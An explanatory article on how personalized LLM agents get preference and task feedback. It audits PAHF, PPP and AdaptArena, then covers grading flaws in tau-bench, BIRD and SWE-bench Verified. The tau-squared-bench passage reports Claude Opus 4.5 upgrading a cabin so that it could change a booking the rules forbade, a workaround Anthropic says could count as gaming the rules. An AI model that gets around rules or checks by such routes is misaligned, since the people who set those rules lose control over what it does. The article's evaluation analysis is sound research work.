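# Ground truth and explicit preference feedback in personalizing AI agents: what methods assume and what real users can supply

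## What a personalized agent has to learn, and who could tell it

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting how a text continues. A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a flight search or a payment service. It runs a search, reads the result, picks a next step and continues until the task is over. Personalization means adapting an agent's behavior to one particular user rather than the average user. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, describe it as letting the same request lead to different outcomes for different people. In their notation, an ordinary agent picks its action *a* by a rule π(*a* | *s*, *h*), where *s* is the situation outside the agent (the request, the search results) and *h* is what the agent has accumulated so far. A personalized agent follows π(*a* | *s*, *h*, *p*),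 where *p* is the user's preferences, which a person or some other source has to supply.

Flight booking is a good example because researchers have long used it and companies now do it with real money. The Paypers' *Travelport, Mastercard complete live agentic flight booking* describes a live transaction in which an agent from the company Booked AI searched for, booked, paid for and ticketed a flight while the customer stayed in the chat. But United Airlines had banned AI agents from booking on customers' behalf by November 2026, as Stoltz (2026) reported in *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents*. PYMNTS's *United Blocks AI Agents as Airbnb and OpenAI Build Their Own* reports that the block covers unauthorized third-party agents and that other travel companies are building their own agents.

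Suppose a traveller lives in Melbourne, Australia, and flies to Washington, D.C., a few times a year. She asks the AI agent that books her flights for the cheapest one on 3 March. The economists Ellis and Huang (2026) use this route and request in *Should I State or Should I Show?* to show how an agent can follow an instruction and still buy the wrong thing.

### Two questions about one ticket

After the agent buys a ticket, one could check whether it did the task correctly by looking at whether the airline has a valid booking in her name, whether the flight leaves on 3 March, and whether it leaves from Melbourne in Australia rather than Melbourne in Florida, which also has an airport. A stranger with her request and the booking record could settle all of this, and a second stranger would agree. This is *task ground truth*, information taken as correct about what the task required or whether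 the agent completed it.

A program can often do the stranger's checking. *τ-bench* (2024), a test for customer-service agents, checks whether the company's database at the end of a conversation matches the one correct final state, and whether the agent gave the customer all the necessary information. The agent scores 1 if it passes both checks and 0 otherwise. In the live booking, the customer approved a flight and a fare, and the payment would have failed if the details had not matched that approval. This protects her against paying for a flight she never agreed to, but it doesn't test whether she would have preferred another one.

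The second question is whether the agent did the task as this person wanted. Ellis and Huang imagine an agent that picks an itinerary with an extremely long layover, which the traveller would have wanted to avoid but never ruled out. The ticket may be nonrefundable. The stranger has nothing to object to, because the cities are right and the fare is the lowest on offer.

*Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) describes each flight by eight numerical features, including price and carrier, and the user's preferences by eight weights, one for each feature. Multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results gives the flight a score, and the user wants the flight with the highest score. Suppose only price and layover matter, and flight A costs $1,400 with a 19-hour layover while flight B costs $1,900 with a 3-hour layover. B costs $500 more and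 saves 16 hours of waiting, or $31.25 per hour saved. The agent should choose B for a traveller who would pay more than that to avoid an hour of waiting and A for one who would pay less, but it can't work out from the flights alone which kind of traveller the user is.

*Preference ground truth* is a record, taken as correct, of what a given user wants. It might be a hidden profile in a simulation, or the choices the user later makes for herself. The agent starts with no such record for the real traveller.

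The wording of the request determines where the line between the two questions falls. If she had written "no layover over four hours", the layover would have been part of the task and the stranger could have checked it. So a builder can turn some matters of taste into matters of fact by getting her to write more down, provided she can foresee what will matter and has the patience to write it. Researchers also draw the line in different places. In *UserBench*, a travel-planning test by Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), a "correct" flight is one that satisfies all of an imaginary traveller's preferences. Scoring well on correctness there is therefore quite different from scoring well on τ-bench.

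### What the traveller can supply

If the answer to the second question depends on her, the evidence has to come from her in some form. *Explicit feedback* is what a user says or marks on purpose to tell the system what they want. For example, she answers a question about layovers, gives the booking two stars, or writes that the connection was too long. *Implicit feedback* is evidence of what a user wants from things they do for another purpose. For example, she rephrases her request because the first results were no use, or she cancels the agent's booking and buys a different flight on the airline's site.

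*Intelligent Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems* (2025) describes the usual trade-off in programs that suggest products or videos. Explicit feedback is clear but scarce, since most users don't consistently rate things, while implicit feedback is abundant but hard to interpret, because a click may be an accident and a purchase may be a gift. If our traveller books a slow, cheap daytime flight for her mother, a program that treats every purchase as evidence of the buyer's taste will wrongly infer that the traveller prefers such flights herself.

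The two categories also overlap. In *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) interviewed users of social media apps and describe people who skip a video quickly so that the app will show them fewer like it. They call this intentional implicit feedback. Such a skip may look the same in the app's log as one made out of boredom.

A second pair of terms describes how a preference becomes known. A *stated preference* is one that the person puts into words, and a *revealed preference* is one that somebody infers from what the person chose. This distinction is separate from the explicit–implicit one, because a person can give explicit feedback without stating a preference. Suppose the agent shows the traveller flights A and B and asks her to pick one. Her pick is explicit feedback, since she makes it to inform the agent, but the preference is revealed, since the agent has to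 infer it from her choice.

A user's instructions and choices can conflict, and the agent then has to decide which to follow. She asks for the cheapest flight, yet on her last five trips she paid extra for a short connection. Ellis and Huang point out that a statement can in principle be as precise as one likes, whereas a limited number of choices typically leaves a preference open. For example, if she picks B over A, and price and waiting time are all she cares about, then an hour of her time is worth at least $31.25 to her, but it could be worth $40 or $400. She could state the exact figure if she knew it, but few people do, and a person who has never thought about layovers will leave them out of the instruction.

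Some sentences contain evidence of both kinds. Lin and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for "the JetBlue flight" when that flight is also expensive. The request identifies one flight, but its wording also suggests that the user cares more about the airline than the price. This may help with the next booking, when the available flights are different.

### How feedback changes the agent

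A builder has two main ways to make feedback change what the agent does later. The system can record the feedback, or the builder can use it to train the model.

Writing it down requires a *user profile*, the stored description of a user's preferences that an agent consults before acting. In *Enabling Personalized Long-term Interactions in LLM-based Agents through Persistent Memory* (2025), the profile starts as a structured record with fixed headings and nothing under them, and a language model fills it in from the conversations. The empty record illustrates the *new-user problem*, which is the lack of any history from which to infer a new user's preferences. On the traveller's first trip, the agent can ask her what she prefers or go by what most people like.

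*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) uses free-form notes instead of fixed headings. After a bad trip, for example, the traveller might write that she would rather pay more than spend a night in an airport.

1. A language model judges whether the message contains anything personal worth keeping. A bare "thank you" would go no further.
2. A language model condenses the message into a short note.
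3. The program looks for the most similar note already on file for this user. If the similarity passes a set threshold, a language model rewrites the old note to take in the new information, and otherwise the program adds the new note to the file.
4. Before a later booking, the program retrieves the few notes closest to the new request, and a summary of them becomes part of the text from which the model works.

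The model itself stays the same and only the text it receives changes, so one message can change the next booking, and the traveller could in principle read her notes and delete one. However, the program may fail to retrieve the relevant note, or the note may be out of date. *Preference drift* is a change in what a user wants that makes stored preferences wrong. Suppose the traveller changes jobs and her new employer pays for her flights. The note that she prefers low fares is still on file and nothing marks it as outdated, so the agent has no obvious reason to ask her.

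During training, the agent attempts many bookings, and the training procedure gives each attempt a number called a *reward*. The procedure then adjusts the model's internal settings so that the kinds of steps that led to high rewards become more likely. The reward may come from a database check that gives 0 or 1, like the one in τ-bench, or it may have degrees. Qian and colleagues award 1.0 for the best option, 0.8 for an option that fits the preferences but isn't the best, and 0 for anything else.

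The word "reward" also has a second use. Lin and colleagues use "reward function" to mean the weights in the user's own preferences. A training reward equals the traveller's reward function only if whoever sets it gives each flight the value she would give it. If the training procedure rewards only low fares, the agent will learn to choose cheap flights even when they have 19-hour layovers.

Training also needs far more data than note-taking, and one person who flies a few times a year produces only a handful of scored trips. Developers therefore tend to pool feedback from many people. Liang and colleagues observe that the standard methods of training on human feedback fit a model to these aggregate preferences, which are roughly those of an average user. Information held inside the model is also hard to revise. Xu and colleagues note that updating it frequently means retraining, which is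 a lot of work to record that one traveller has changed jobs. But training may well suit skills that serve every user, such as recognizing when a request is too vague to act on. A developer can train those skills on many users and keep each person's tastes in a profile.

### The two assumptions

Notes and rewards have to be based on some information. Many methods assume that the system learns after each task whether the agent did it correctly, and that the user states preferences, answers questions and corrects mistakes. The method of Liang and colleagues, for example, assumes that every request has a best action given what the user really wants, and that the user speaks up when the agent takes a different one.

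In a simulation, both assumptions hold because the designer builds them in. A *simulated user* is a program, usually a language model given a description of a person, that plays the user in training or testing. The designer writes, for example, that a traveller prefers direct flights. The program that plays her uses that sentence to answer the agent, and the program that scores the agent's work is given the same sentence, so neither has to discover her preference.

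Qian and colleagues call their simulated traveller an "oracle user" because it has access to the hidden preferences. It expresses them only indirectly, for example by remarking that it keeps a tight schedule when it prefers direct flights. It reveals a preference when the agent asks a relevant question, and volunteers one if the conversation goes several turns without progress, when a real traveller might just quit. The flight task in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) gives the assistant even more help. The user's weights on departure time, duration, stops and price stay constant, so preferences never drift, and the assistant observes which flight the user liked best at the end of every round.

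Using human participants does not by itself remove the assumptions. Lin and colleagues recruited human players for their booking game, but they drew the preference weights at random and gave them to whoever played the traveller. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), a human annotator who books a one-way flight from New York to Seattle follows an assigned task and role-playing rules. In both studies, participants write their own messages, but the designers assign their preferences and can look them up.

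Ellis and Huang instead have subjects choose between lotteries according to their own tastes, then judge the agent by what the same subjects choose in a later round. This provides ground truth about actual people's preferences. But getting it for our traveller would mean asking her to pick her own flights, which is the work she wanted to hand over.

For a real user the builder has to look elsewhere, and the candidates are these:

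- Task checks compare the booking record with the request.
- Questions get her view of layovers before the agent pays for one.
- Ratings give her verdict on a trip as stars or a thumb up or down.
- Messages and edits show where she rephrased a request or altered a draft itinerary.
- Choices and recorded activity include the tickets she bought herself and the searches she ran.
- Simulated users stand in for her with answers that a language model makes up from a description.

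## Checking what a published method takes as given

Papers on personalized agents report how often the agent succeeded, but a builder also needs to know what information the agent received along the way. A success rate measured with a tireless simulated traveller may not hold for a real one who ignores half the agent's questions and never reports a mistake. Few papers list this information in one place, but a reader can compile the list.

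### The audit

Go through the method three times: once for training, when developers adjust the model, once for use, when the agent works for a customer, and once for testing, when researchers score it. Each time:

1. List every signal the method receives, meaning every piece of information about what the user wants or whether the agent got it right.
2. Write down who or what supplies the signal. It may be a person, a program that can read a hidden profile, or a language model playing a user.
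3. Find out whether the signal can be wrong or missing in the experiment, and what the method does in that case.
4. Ask whether a real user would supply it, and would go on supplying it after the first week.

A reader can start with the formulas, where a star on a symbol, as in *a*\* for the best action, usually marks something the researchers know and the agent doesn't. The reader can then look for where the agent learns it. The instructions for the simulated users, which tend to be in an appendix, show how much those users know and how helpfully they answer. The reward formula shows what information the training procedure uses.

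The three stages need separate lists because a missing signal has different consequences in each. Suppose a developer trains a booking agent on thousands of imaginary trips, and a program that knows each imaginary traveller's preferences scores every trip. The traveller in Melbourne never has to supply those scores, but the skills the agent learned on imaginary people have to work on her. If the agent needs her correction after each bad booking, it stops learning when she says nothing. If the test relies on a hidden profile to decide which flight was right, nobody can repeat the test on her without a substitute for that profile.

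The effects of wrong and missing signals also need to be checked separately. A wrong correction makes the agent store a false note, but if the user doesn't correct a note at all, the old one stays and the agent may take the user's silence for approval.

### PAHF and the user who corrects every mistake

Personalized Agents from Human Feedback (PAHF) is the note-keeping method that Liang and colleagues published in February 2026. It runs in a three-step loop. The agent first looks for a relevant note, and if it finds none and the request is ambiguous, it asks the user a question. Then it acts. Finally, the user corrects the action if it is wrong. The agent adds both the answer and the correction to its notes.

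The loop relies on a hidden preference state, *M*\*, which fully describes what the user wants at that moment. The best action under *M*\* is *a*\*, and any other action counts as an error. The agent sees neither *M*\* nor *a*\*, but the simulated users answer from *M*\*, and the scoring program computes *a*\* from it.

Liang and colleagues built two sets of tasks. In one, 40 simulated people ask a household robot to fetch things or put them away. Alex, for example, usually drinks black coffee but wants herbal tea when drowsy and ice-cold water when dehydrated. The researchers made the tastes unconventional so that an agent couldn't succeed by guessing what most people like.

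In the other, an agent shops online for 20 simulated people. It sees three products and buys one or none. For every feature, such as a laptop's charger type, each person has values they prefer, accept or reject, and one rejected value makes a product wrong. Before the purchase, a language model answers the agent's question. Afterward, a rule-based judge, a program that has the person's list, checks the product and names the feature at fault if there is one. In the flight example, this would be like someone telling the agent after every bad ticket that the layover was the problem and everything else was fine.

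The experiment has four phases.

1. The agent starts with no notes and goes through the tasks several times, with questions and corrections.
2. It handles new tasks for the same people from its notes alone.
3. The tasks from phase 1 come back, but the people's preferences have changed. In the household the designers reverse them, so that a drowsy Alex now wants an energy drink. In the shop they reshuffle them at random.
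4. The agent again works from its notes alone, now for the changed people.

The table gives the percentage of tasks that each version of the agent got right in the two test phases. OpenAI's GPT-4o both ran the agent and simulated the users.

| Version of the agent | Household, before change | Household, after change | Shop, before change | Shop, after change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
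| Questions only | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Corrections only | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Both (PAHF) | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

Corrections account for most of the improvement. In the household after the change, the version with corrections alone scored 68.3% and the full method scored 68.8%. This difference is smaller than the uncertainty reported for each score, which is more than a point. (The paper's text gives 67.9% and 70.5% as the scores after the change, but its table shows that they come from before it.) Questions are most useful at the beginning, when the agent would otherwise have to make a mistake to learn anything.

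After the change in the household, the version with only questions did worse than the version with no memory. The questions-only version already had a confident note about each person, so it didn't ask and kept serving the old drink. But the same version improved in the shop, from 34.4% to 56.0%, so the household result doesn't hold for questions in general. The no-memory version's household score rose by 12.5 points, which is odd because that version can't learn. Perhaps reversing unconventional tastes makes them more ordinary and so easier to guess.

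The simulated people give very clear corrections. In one of the paper's sample exchanges, the robot brings the wrong drink and the person replies, "You might not know that I changed my previous preference for herbal tea", then names coffee as the new favorite and asks for it. The robot gets the old preference, the new one and the right action in a single message. The simulated people also speak up after every error, so silence reliably means that the action was right. But our traveller may say nothing because she is satisfied or because she is boarding a plane. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that PAHF doesn't handle inconsistent or mistaken feedback.

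The simulated householder in *ProPerSim* also supplies feedback readily, rating how well each of the assistant's suggestions fits, and the assistant learns from the ratings.

### What happens to the guarantee when users stay silent

Liang and colleagues also prove a limit on how many errors PAHF can be expected to make. The limit is O(*K* + *γTm*⁻ᵏ), where:

- *T* is the number of requests.
- *K* is the largest number of times the user's preferences change over those requests.
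- *γ* (gamma) is the fraction of requests that are ambiguous, which means that even the best possible guess from what the agent knows has at least some fixed chance of being wrong.
- *m* is the number of possible answers to each question the agent asks.
- *k* is the number of questions it asks about each ambiguous request.
- O(…) means "at most a constant multiple of", where the constant doesn't depend on the other quantities.

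The first term covers requests that look clear to the agent. When the user's preferences change, the agent doesn't notice and makes an error. The user's correction reveals the right action, and the agent gets such requests right until the next change. So *K* changes cause at most *K* errors.

The second term covers the *γT* ambiguous requests. The proof assumes truthful answers and well-chosen questions, each of which divides the chance of a wrong action by at least *m*. With three possible answers, one question cuts that chance to at most a third of its original value, and two cut it to at most a ninth.

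Suppose the constants are 1 and a user makes 1,000 requests, 300 of them ambiguous, and changes her preferences five times. If the agent asks two questions per task, with three possible answers each, the ambiguous requests produce 300 ÷ 9 ≈ 33 errors and the preference changes produce 5, for a total of about 38. If the agent may ask only one question per task, as in the experiments, the ambiguous requests produce 100 errors and the total is 105.

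Suppose the user corrects only one mistake in ten, at random. Liang and colleagues don't treat this case, so the arithmetic here extends their formula and is not their result. After a change, the agent repeats the same error until the user corrects it, which takes 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10 errors on average, including the corrected one. Five changes then lead to an average of 50 errors instead of 5, and the total, with two questions per ambiguous request, rises from about 38 to about 83. More generally, if *c* is the chance that the user corrects a given mistake, the first term becomes *K* ÷ *c*.

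This extension stops being useful as *c* approaches zero, because the agent may never detect one change before the next one comes. But the proof covers the case where the agent uses no corrections. With two possible actions and a single change at a random time, any such agent makes at least *T*/4 errors on average, or 250 in 1,000 requests.

The proof also assumes that each correction contains enough information to identify the right action. If the traveller had four flights to choose from and only marks the booking as bad, she has ruled out one flight and left three. Even the shop's judge doesn't always provide enough information, since knowing that a charger type is wrong may not tell the agent which type is right. Learning in the shop experiment is therefore somewhat harder than in the theory, though still much easier than learning from a customer who closes the app.

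### UserVille and PPP: a user who has already written everything down

*Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, November 2025) introduces a simulated environment called UserVille and uses it for a training method called PPP, for "productive, proactive and personalized". PPP changes the model itself and gets most of its signals during training, whereas PAHF needs the user's feedback while the agent is in use.

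The agent either reads a bug report and names the functions that a programmer should change, or answers difficult research questions by searching a collection of documents. Both kinds of task come from existing test sets that already include the right answers, so nobody has to collect the task ground truth.

To make the agent depend on the user, a language model rewrites each detailed request into a vague one that keeps at most one key detail. This shortens the software reports from an average of 194 words to 11. One research request describes an author who studied and worked in Nepal and the United States, worked as a biotechnologist, and published an article with eight co-authors in 2021. The vague version asks only which company employed an author who had worked in Nepal. The simulated user answers the agent's questions using the original request.

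This is convenient, but it means that the user has already worked out exactly what they want and written it down, so the agent only has to elicit it. The traveller who never thought about layovers has no written preference about them, and the agent can't get one from her by asking. UserVille is more realistic than PAHF in that its simulated users can say "I don't know" or refuse to answer.

Each simulated user also has one of 20 written preferences. The researchers trained on 12, such as wanting very short questions, one question at a time, only multiple-choice questions, or no questions at all. They kept eight for testing, including preferences for questions in Italian, questions without commas and questions that contain a joke. All 20 describe how the agent should ask questions, not what the user wants done. In the flight example, PPP would learn to ask the traveller about layovers in the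 form she likes, but the personalization score wouldn't show whether it bought her the right ticket.

The agent seems to be given these preferences rather than discover them. Sun and colleagues refer to complying with the user's "stated preference", and an agent could hardly ask its first question in Italian unless it had been instructed to. The score therefore measures how well the agent follows an instruction about style.

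The training reward is the sum of three parts:

- The task reward depends on whether the agent found the right functions or the right answer.
- The effort reward depends on how hard the questions were for the user. A question is low-effort if the original request contains the answer, medium-effort if the user can't or won't answer, and high-effort if answering requires information beyond the original request. The agent gains 0.05 if all its questions are low-effort, and loses 0.1 for each medium-effort question and 0.5 for each high-effort one.
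- The preference reward adds 0.05 if the agent complies fully and subtracts points if it doesn't. A question that isn't multiple-choice costs 0.5 with a user who answers only those, and asking anything costs 1 with a user who wants no questions.

One bad question can cancel most of the agent's score for the task. Suppose the agent scores 0.8 for the task, and the user accepts only multiple-choice questions. If it asks one low-effort question in the right form, its total is 0.8 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.9. If it then adds an open question that the user can't answer, it loses both bonuses, plus 0.1 for the effort and 0.5 for the form, which leaves 0.2.

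Sun and colleagues write that every preference has its own reward function, but their table gives none for two of them: having no particular preference, and being a professional who can answer technical questions. Some of the functions apply a simple rule, such as counting the turns in which the agent asked something. For other preferences, the language model that plays the user also judges the result, such as whether a joke is clearly humorous.

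The researchers scored the agents on vague requests, averaged over all 20 preferences. In the software columns below, the task score combines the share of the agent's chosen functions that were right with the share of the right functions that it found. The effort score is the percentage of sessions that required little effort from the user, and the preference score is the percentage that followed the user's preference, among sessions in which the agent asked anything. The overall average also includes the research tasks.

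| Agent | Software: task | Software: effort | Software: preference | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 36.6 | 13.0 | 40.4 |
| Starting model, before PPP | 38.6 | 43.7 | 69.1 | 45.3 |
| PPP | 56.3 | 75.6 | 89.3 | 62.0 |
| PPP without effort reward | 53.4 | 37.8 | 94.2 | 55.1 |
| PPP without preference reward | 55.5 | 87.2 | 47.3 | 53.2 |
| Task reward only | 56.8 | 42.5 | 57.4 | 45.0 |

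PPP beats GPT-5, OpenAI's main model when the paper appeared, by 21.6 points on average, and the model it was trained from by 16.7. But nearly nine tenths of the lead over GPT-5 comes from the effort and preference scores on the software tasks. PPP's training directly rewarded both qualities, and GPT-5 had no such training. The two are almost level at finding the right functions.

The last three rows are *ablations*, experiments that remove one part of a method to see what it contributes. On the software tasks, removing the preference reward lowered the preference score from 89.3 to 47.3, and removing the effort reward lowered the effort score from 75.6 to 37.8. The software task score barely changed either time, and was highest with the task reward alone. So a builder who can't obtain the two user signals can still train an agent to find the faulty functions, but should expect it to get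 worse at interacting with users.

UserVille's effort grade can be computed only in a simulation, because the grader compares the agent's question with the user's full original request. A real user who types a short request hasn't written a fuller version. But the grade is a training signal, so this is a serious problem only if the skill the agent learns in simulation fails to transfer to real users.

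### The study with 33 programmers

Sun and colleagues tested this with 33 human participants, who used PPP, GPT-5 and the starting model on software problems. The study has 300 evaluations, covering 100 tasks with each of three agents. But the described procedure gives each participant one task and one agent, which would produce only 33 evaluations. The participants must have averaged about nine each to reach 300, and the paper doesn't state how many each person did.

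Nine ratings from one person are weaker evidence than one rating each from nine people, because someone who dislikes interruptions will probably mark down every talkative agent they rate. If a few participants did most of the sessions, the comparison would mostly reflect their tastes.

The participants could also see the complete problem description and the reference solution, the code change that fixed the fault. They knew at least as much as the simulated user, whereas someone who reports a real fault knows neither the full diagnosis nor the fix. In their written comments, some criticized GPT-5 for making changes that differed from the reference solution, a complaint no ordinary user could make. They also faulted agents for ignoring "required styles" such as multiple choice, which suggests that the researchers had assigned those preferences too.

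The comments on PPP are still useful. Participants found that it often asked clarifying questions and often kept to the required form, but sometimes repeated questions, asked too many or made them too general. It could also get stuck in a loop when the user couldn't provide the details it asked for. Real users often won't be able to provide them, so a builder should test this case first.

### How much a correct preference is worth

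In both systems, the agent has access to someone who knows the right answer about the user. In *ADAPTARENA*, Shin, Lù and colleagues (2026) measured how much such access helps by giving the same agents different amounts of information about the same users.

The test, published in September 2026, has 480 tasks on working copies of a shopping website, a discussion forum and a map service. Its ten imaginary users each have twelve preferences, such as a diet, a phone model and a means of transport. Half of the tasks depend on one preference and half on two, and the requests leave these preferences out. For example, a user asks how long it takes to get from Cornell Tech to the Empire State Building, and the right answer is the driving time because this user prefers to drive.

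Shin and colleagues compared four conditions. With *no profile*, the agent sees only the request. With a *reconstructed profile*, it gets a summary that a language model wrote from records of the user's earlier activity. With the *full profile*, it gets all twelve true preferences and must work out which ones matter. In the *oracle* condition, it gets only what the task requires. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

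| Model | No profile | Reconstructed profile | Full profile | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 7.7 | 17.7 | 68.3 | 82.9 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 9.2 | 17.7 | 56.0 | 72.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.0 | 14.2 | 51.0 | 71.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 7.9 | 14.2 | 41.9 | 62.9 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 9.0 | 15.0 | 46.5 | 66.9 |
| Qwen-3-VL-32B | 7.3 | 15.4 | 25.2 | 40.8 |

Averaged over the six models, success rises from 8% with no profile to 66% in the oracle condition. Giving the agent the right preference therefore raises success by about 58 percentage points on these tasks, far more than the difference between the best and worst models in any column.

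Agents score 18 points lower on average with the full profile than with the oracle because they have to pick out the relevant preference. One agent looking for blue cheese correctly applied the user's preference for European cheese, but also applied an unrelated preference about how to sort products and ended up with the wrong item. A longer profile gives an agent more chances to make this kind of mistake.

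The reconstructed profile is less realistic than it looks, because the activity records came from a language model rather than real users. Shin and colleagues had the model carry out tasks with the preference written into its instructions, such as "I prefer driving", and then built the profile from its recorded thoughts and actions. The thoughts can simply repeat the preference, so part of the answer leaks into the profile. Even so, the profiles captured only about 52% of the true preferences, and the best models completed 17.7% of the tasks.

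The researchers also built an agent that avoids this leak. It searches screenshots of the user's past sessions, picks the two most relevant, and infers the preference from them. It completed between 10.4% and 15.6% of the tasks. When the researchers gave it the history of a user with opposite tastes, its success rate with Gemini-3-Pro fell from 15.6% to 7.5%, about the same as with no profile, so the gain seems to come from the user's own history rather than from general hints about the websites.

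Most of the failures happened after the search. For 72% of the tasks, the agent retrieved a session showing a relevant preference, but its behavior matched the user's preference in only 22.5% to 29.8% of tasks, depending on the model. Two people who looked through half of the histories could identify the preference 86% of the time on average, so the histories usually contained enough evidence.

Knowing the preference doesn't guarantee success. Gemini-3-Pro completed 47% of the attempts in which it acted on the right preference. The others failed for ordinary reasons, such as a click that didn't work or an agent that kept checking pages after it had found the answer. Better models will probably reduce these failures, but they will still have to find out preferences such as whether the user drives or cycles.

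A builder can use AdaptArena to judge other methods' claims. An agent that scores 80% with the user's preference in its instructions has shown that it can follow an instruction, and its score without the preference could be a tenth of that. PPP's preference score is comparable to scores in the oracle condition, since the agent appears to be given the one relevant preference. PAHF starts with an empty profile, but its simulated users state a preference for the agent to record whenever it asks or makes a mistake.

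### The two audits

PAHF has no entry for training because its model never changes. The paper uses "training" to mean collecting notes, which would happen during use.

| System and stage | Signal | Who supplies it | Can it be wrong or missing in the experiment? | Would a real user supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAHF, use | Answer to one question per ambiguous task | Language model with a written description of the person | Never missing by design; the proof assumes it is true | Often, if the question is short and she knows the answer |
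| PAHF, use | Correction after every error | Language model in the household, rule-based judge in the shop | Never missing by design; the shop's judge is always right | Not after every error, and seldom with the exact cause |
| PAHF, testing | The correct action | Program that applies the hidden preferences | Neither | No, unless she does the task herself |
| PPP, training | The correct functions or answer | Existing test sets | Never missing | She doesn't have to, because developers supply it |
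| PPP, training | Effort grade for each question | Language model that holds the full request | Never missing; the model can misjudge | No, because there is no full request to compare with |
| PPP, training | Whether the agent followed the preference | Simple rules or a language model | Missing for two of the 20 preferences; the model can misjudge | Only as an occasional complaint |
| PPP, use | Preference about how to ask questions | Written description, apparently given to the agent | Neither | Possibly, on a settings page |
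| PPP, use | Answers to questions | Language model that holds the full request | Missing when the request lacks the answer or the user refuses | In part, since she may not know |
| PPP, testing | Task, effort and preference scores | The same sources as in training | As in training | No |
| PPP, testing with people | Answers and ratings | 33 participants who saw the problem and its solution | Both are possible | Yes, but without knowing the solution |

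## Establishing whether the task was done correctly

PAHF and PPP could score every task against an answer key prepared in advance. A real customer's flight booking has no answer key, so developers need another source of ground truth. The easiest to use is a program that inspects the result. Reference answers and software tests take more work, followed by experts, the user's own verdict, and events that reveal the truth weeks later. All of these sources are sometimes wrong, and a wrong verdict can add a preference to the user's profile that she doesn't have.

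### Checking the final state

A state check, such as τ-bench's database comparison, suits tasks that end in a record like a booking, refund or calendar entry. The developer pays to write the check, which then costs almost nothing to run. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends τ-bench partly because this check gives "unambiguous success criteria", though an unambiguous verdict can still be wrong.

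One way to check whether a benchmark grades tasks correctly is to test an agent that does nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent returning empty responses passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and beat an agent built on GPT-4o. Some of those tasks ask for things the airline forbids, such as changing a nonrefundable ticket. The correct response to these requests leaves the database unchanged, and so does an agent that does nothing.

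The revised version, τ²-bench, has the same fault. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer who asked to return two orders. The agent transferred the customer to a human without using the return tool, and the checker marked the task as passed.

A faulty average can also hide agents that do nothing. Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) found in *J-tau* that the benchmark retried empty responses up to three times and then left them out of the score. A small model, Qwen3.5-4B, ended 75 of its 150 airline trials with empty responses and still scored 93.3%. When the researchers counted empty and malformed responses as failures, it scored 28.7%.

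State checks can also reject good work. In one τ²-bench task, a customer wants to change a basic economy booking, which the airline's rules don't allow. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* describes how the model upgraded the cabin, which the rules do allow, and then changed the flight. The checker scored this as a failure because the expected outcome was a refusal. Anthropic considers the solution legitimate, but says that in other contexts such a workaround could count as gaming the rules. If the airline meant to prevent changes by any route, the checker was right, so even here, whether the task was done correctly depends on what the airline wanted.

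In other tasks, the checker scores the customer's preference as a fact. Yano and colleagues judged about 10% of the airline and retail tasks to be invalid. In one kind of invalid task, the customer has several payment cards and the script doesn't say which to use. The agent has to pick one, and it passes only if its pick happens to match the reference solution.

A narrow check also misses damage elsewhere. In one of the 201 tasks in *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), the agent has to move a review meeting to 11 a.m. Some attendees are from outside the company, and the agent shouldn't send them new invitations unless asked. A program that checks only the meeting's new time would miss any such invitations. Zhu and colleagues recommend checking parts of the database that the task shouldn't change, and accepting every final state that would count as success.

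Automatically written checks can't yet reliably establish whether a task was done correctly. *Veritas* (2026) derived checks from the reference actions of τ²-bench's airline and banking tasks. On some tasks, the checks caught an average of 53% of near-misses, and on others they did not distinguish a correct run from one that did nothing.

A live booking has no reference database, but a program can still check whether the booking meets the terms of the request, including whether any flight in the search results had a lower fare. The fare check requires the agent to save the search results when it buys the ticket, because fares change. It will still miss any cheaper flight that the search did not return.

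### Reference answers and software tests

If a task ends in an answer, an expert can write the correct answer beforehand. This suits questions with one right answer, but the developer has to pay for the expert's time on every question. Experts also make mistakes. *SALUS* (2026) examined BIRD, a benchmark in which models turn questions into database queries. A manual review of 200 randomly chosen tasks found errors in 68 (34%). The benchmark's maintainers had changed only 21 of those 68 in their November 2025 update.

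Such errors can change which system looks best. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) ranked systems on a subset of BIRD before and after correcting it. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.32, where 1 would mean the same order. Rankings on the uncorrected subset and the full benchmark had a correlation of 0.85, so most of the change came from the corrections rather than the choice of subset.

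A bug can have many correct fixes, so developers usually test the code rather than compare it with a model answer. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source projects, and an agent solves one if its code passes the tests that come with the original human fix. Experts selected these problems by screening 1,699 candidates, with three people reviewing each.

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 of the problems, with at least six engineers reviewing each. At least 59.4% had material flaws:

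- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and rejected code that worked. One test looks for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentions.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and required things the description didn't ask for. One description covers a single fault, but its tests cover three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

OpenAI audited only problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts, so the 59.4% flaw rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, which means at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems are flawed. Epoch AI once estimated 5% to 10%.

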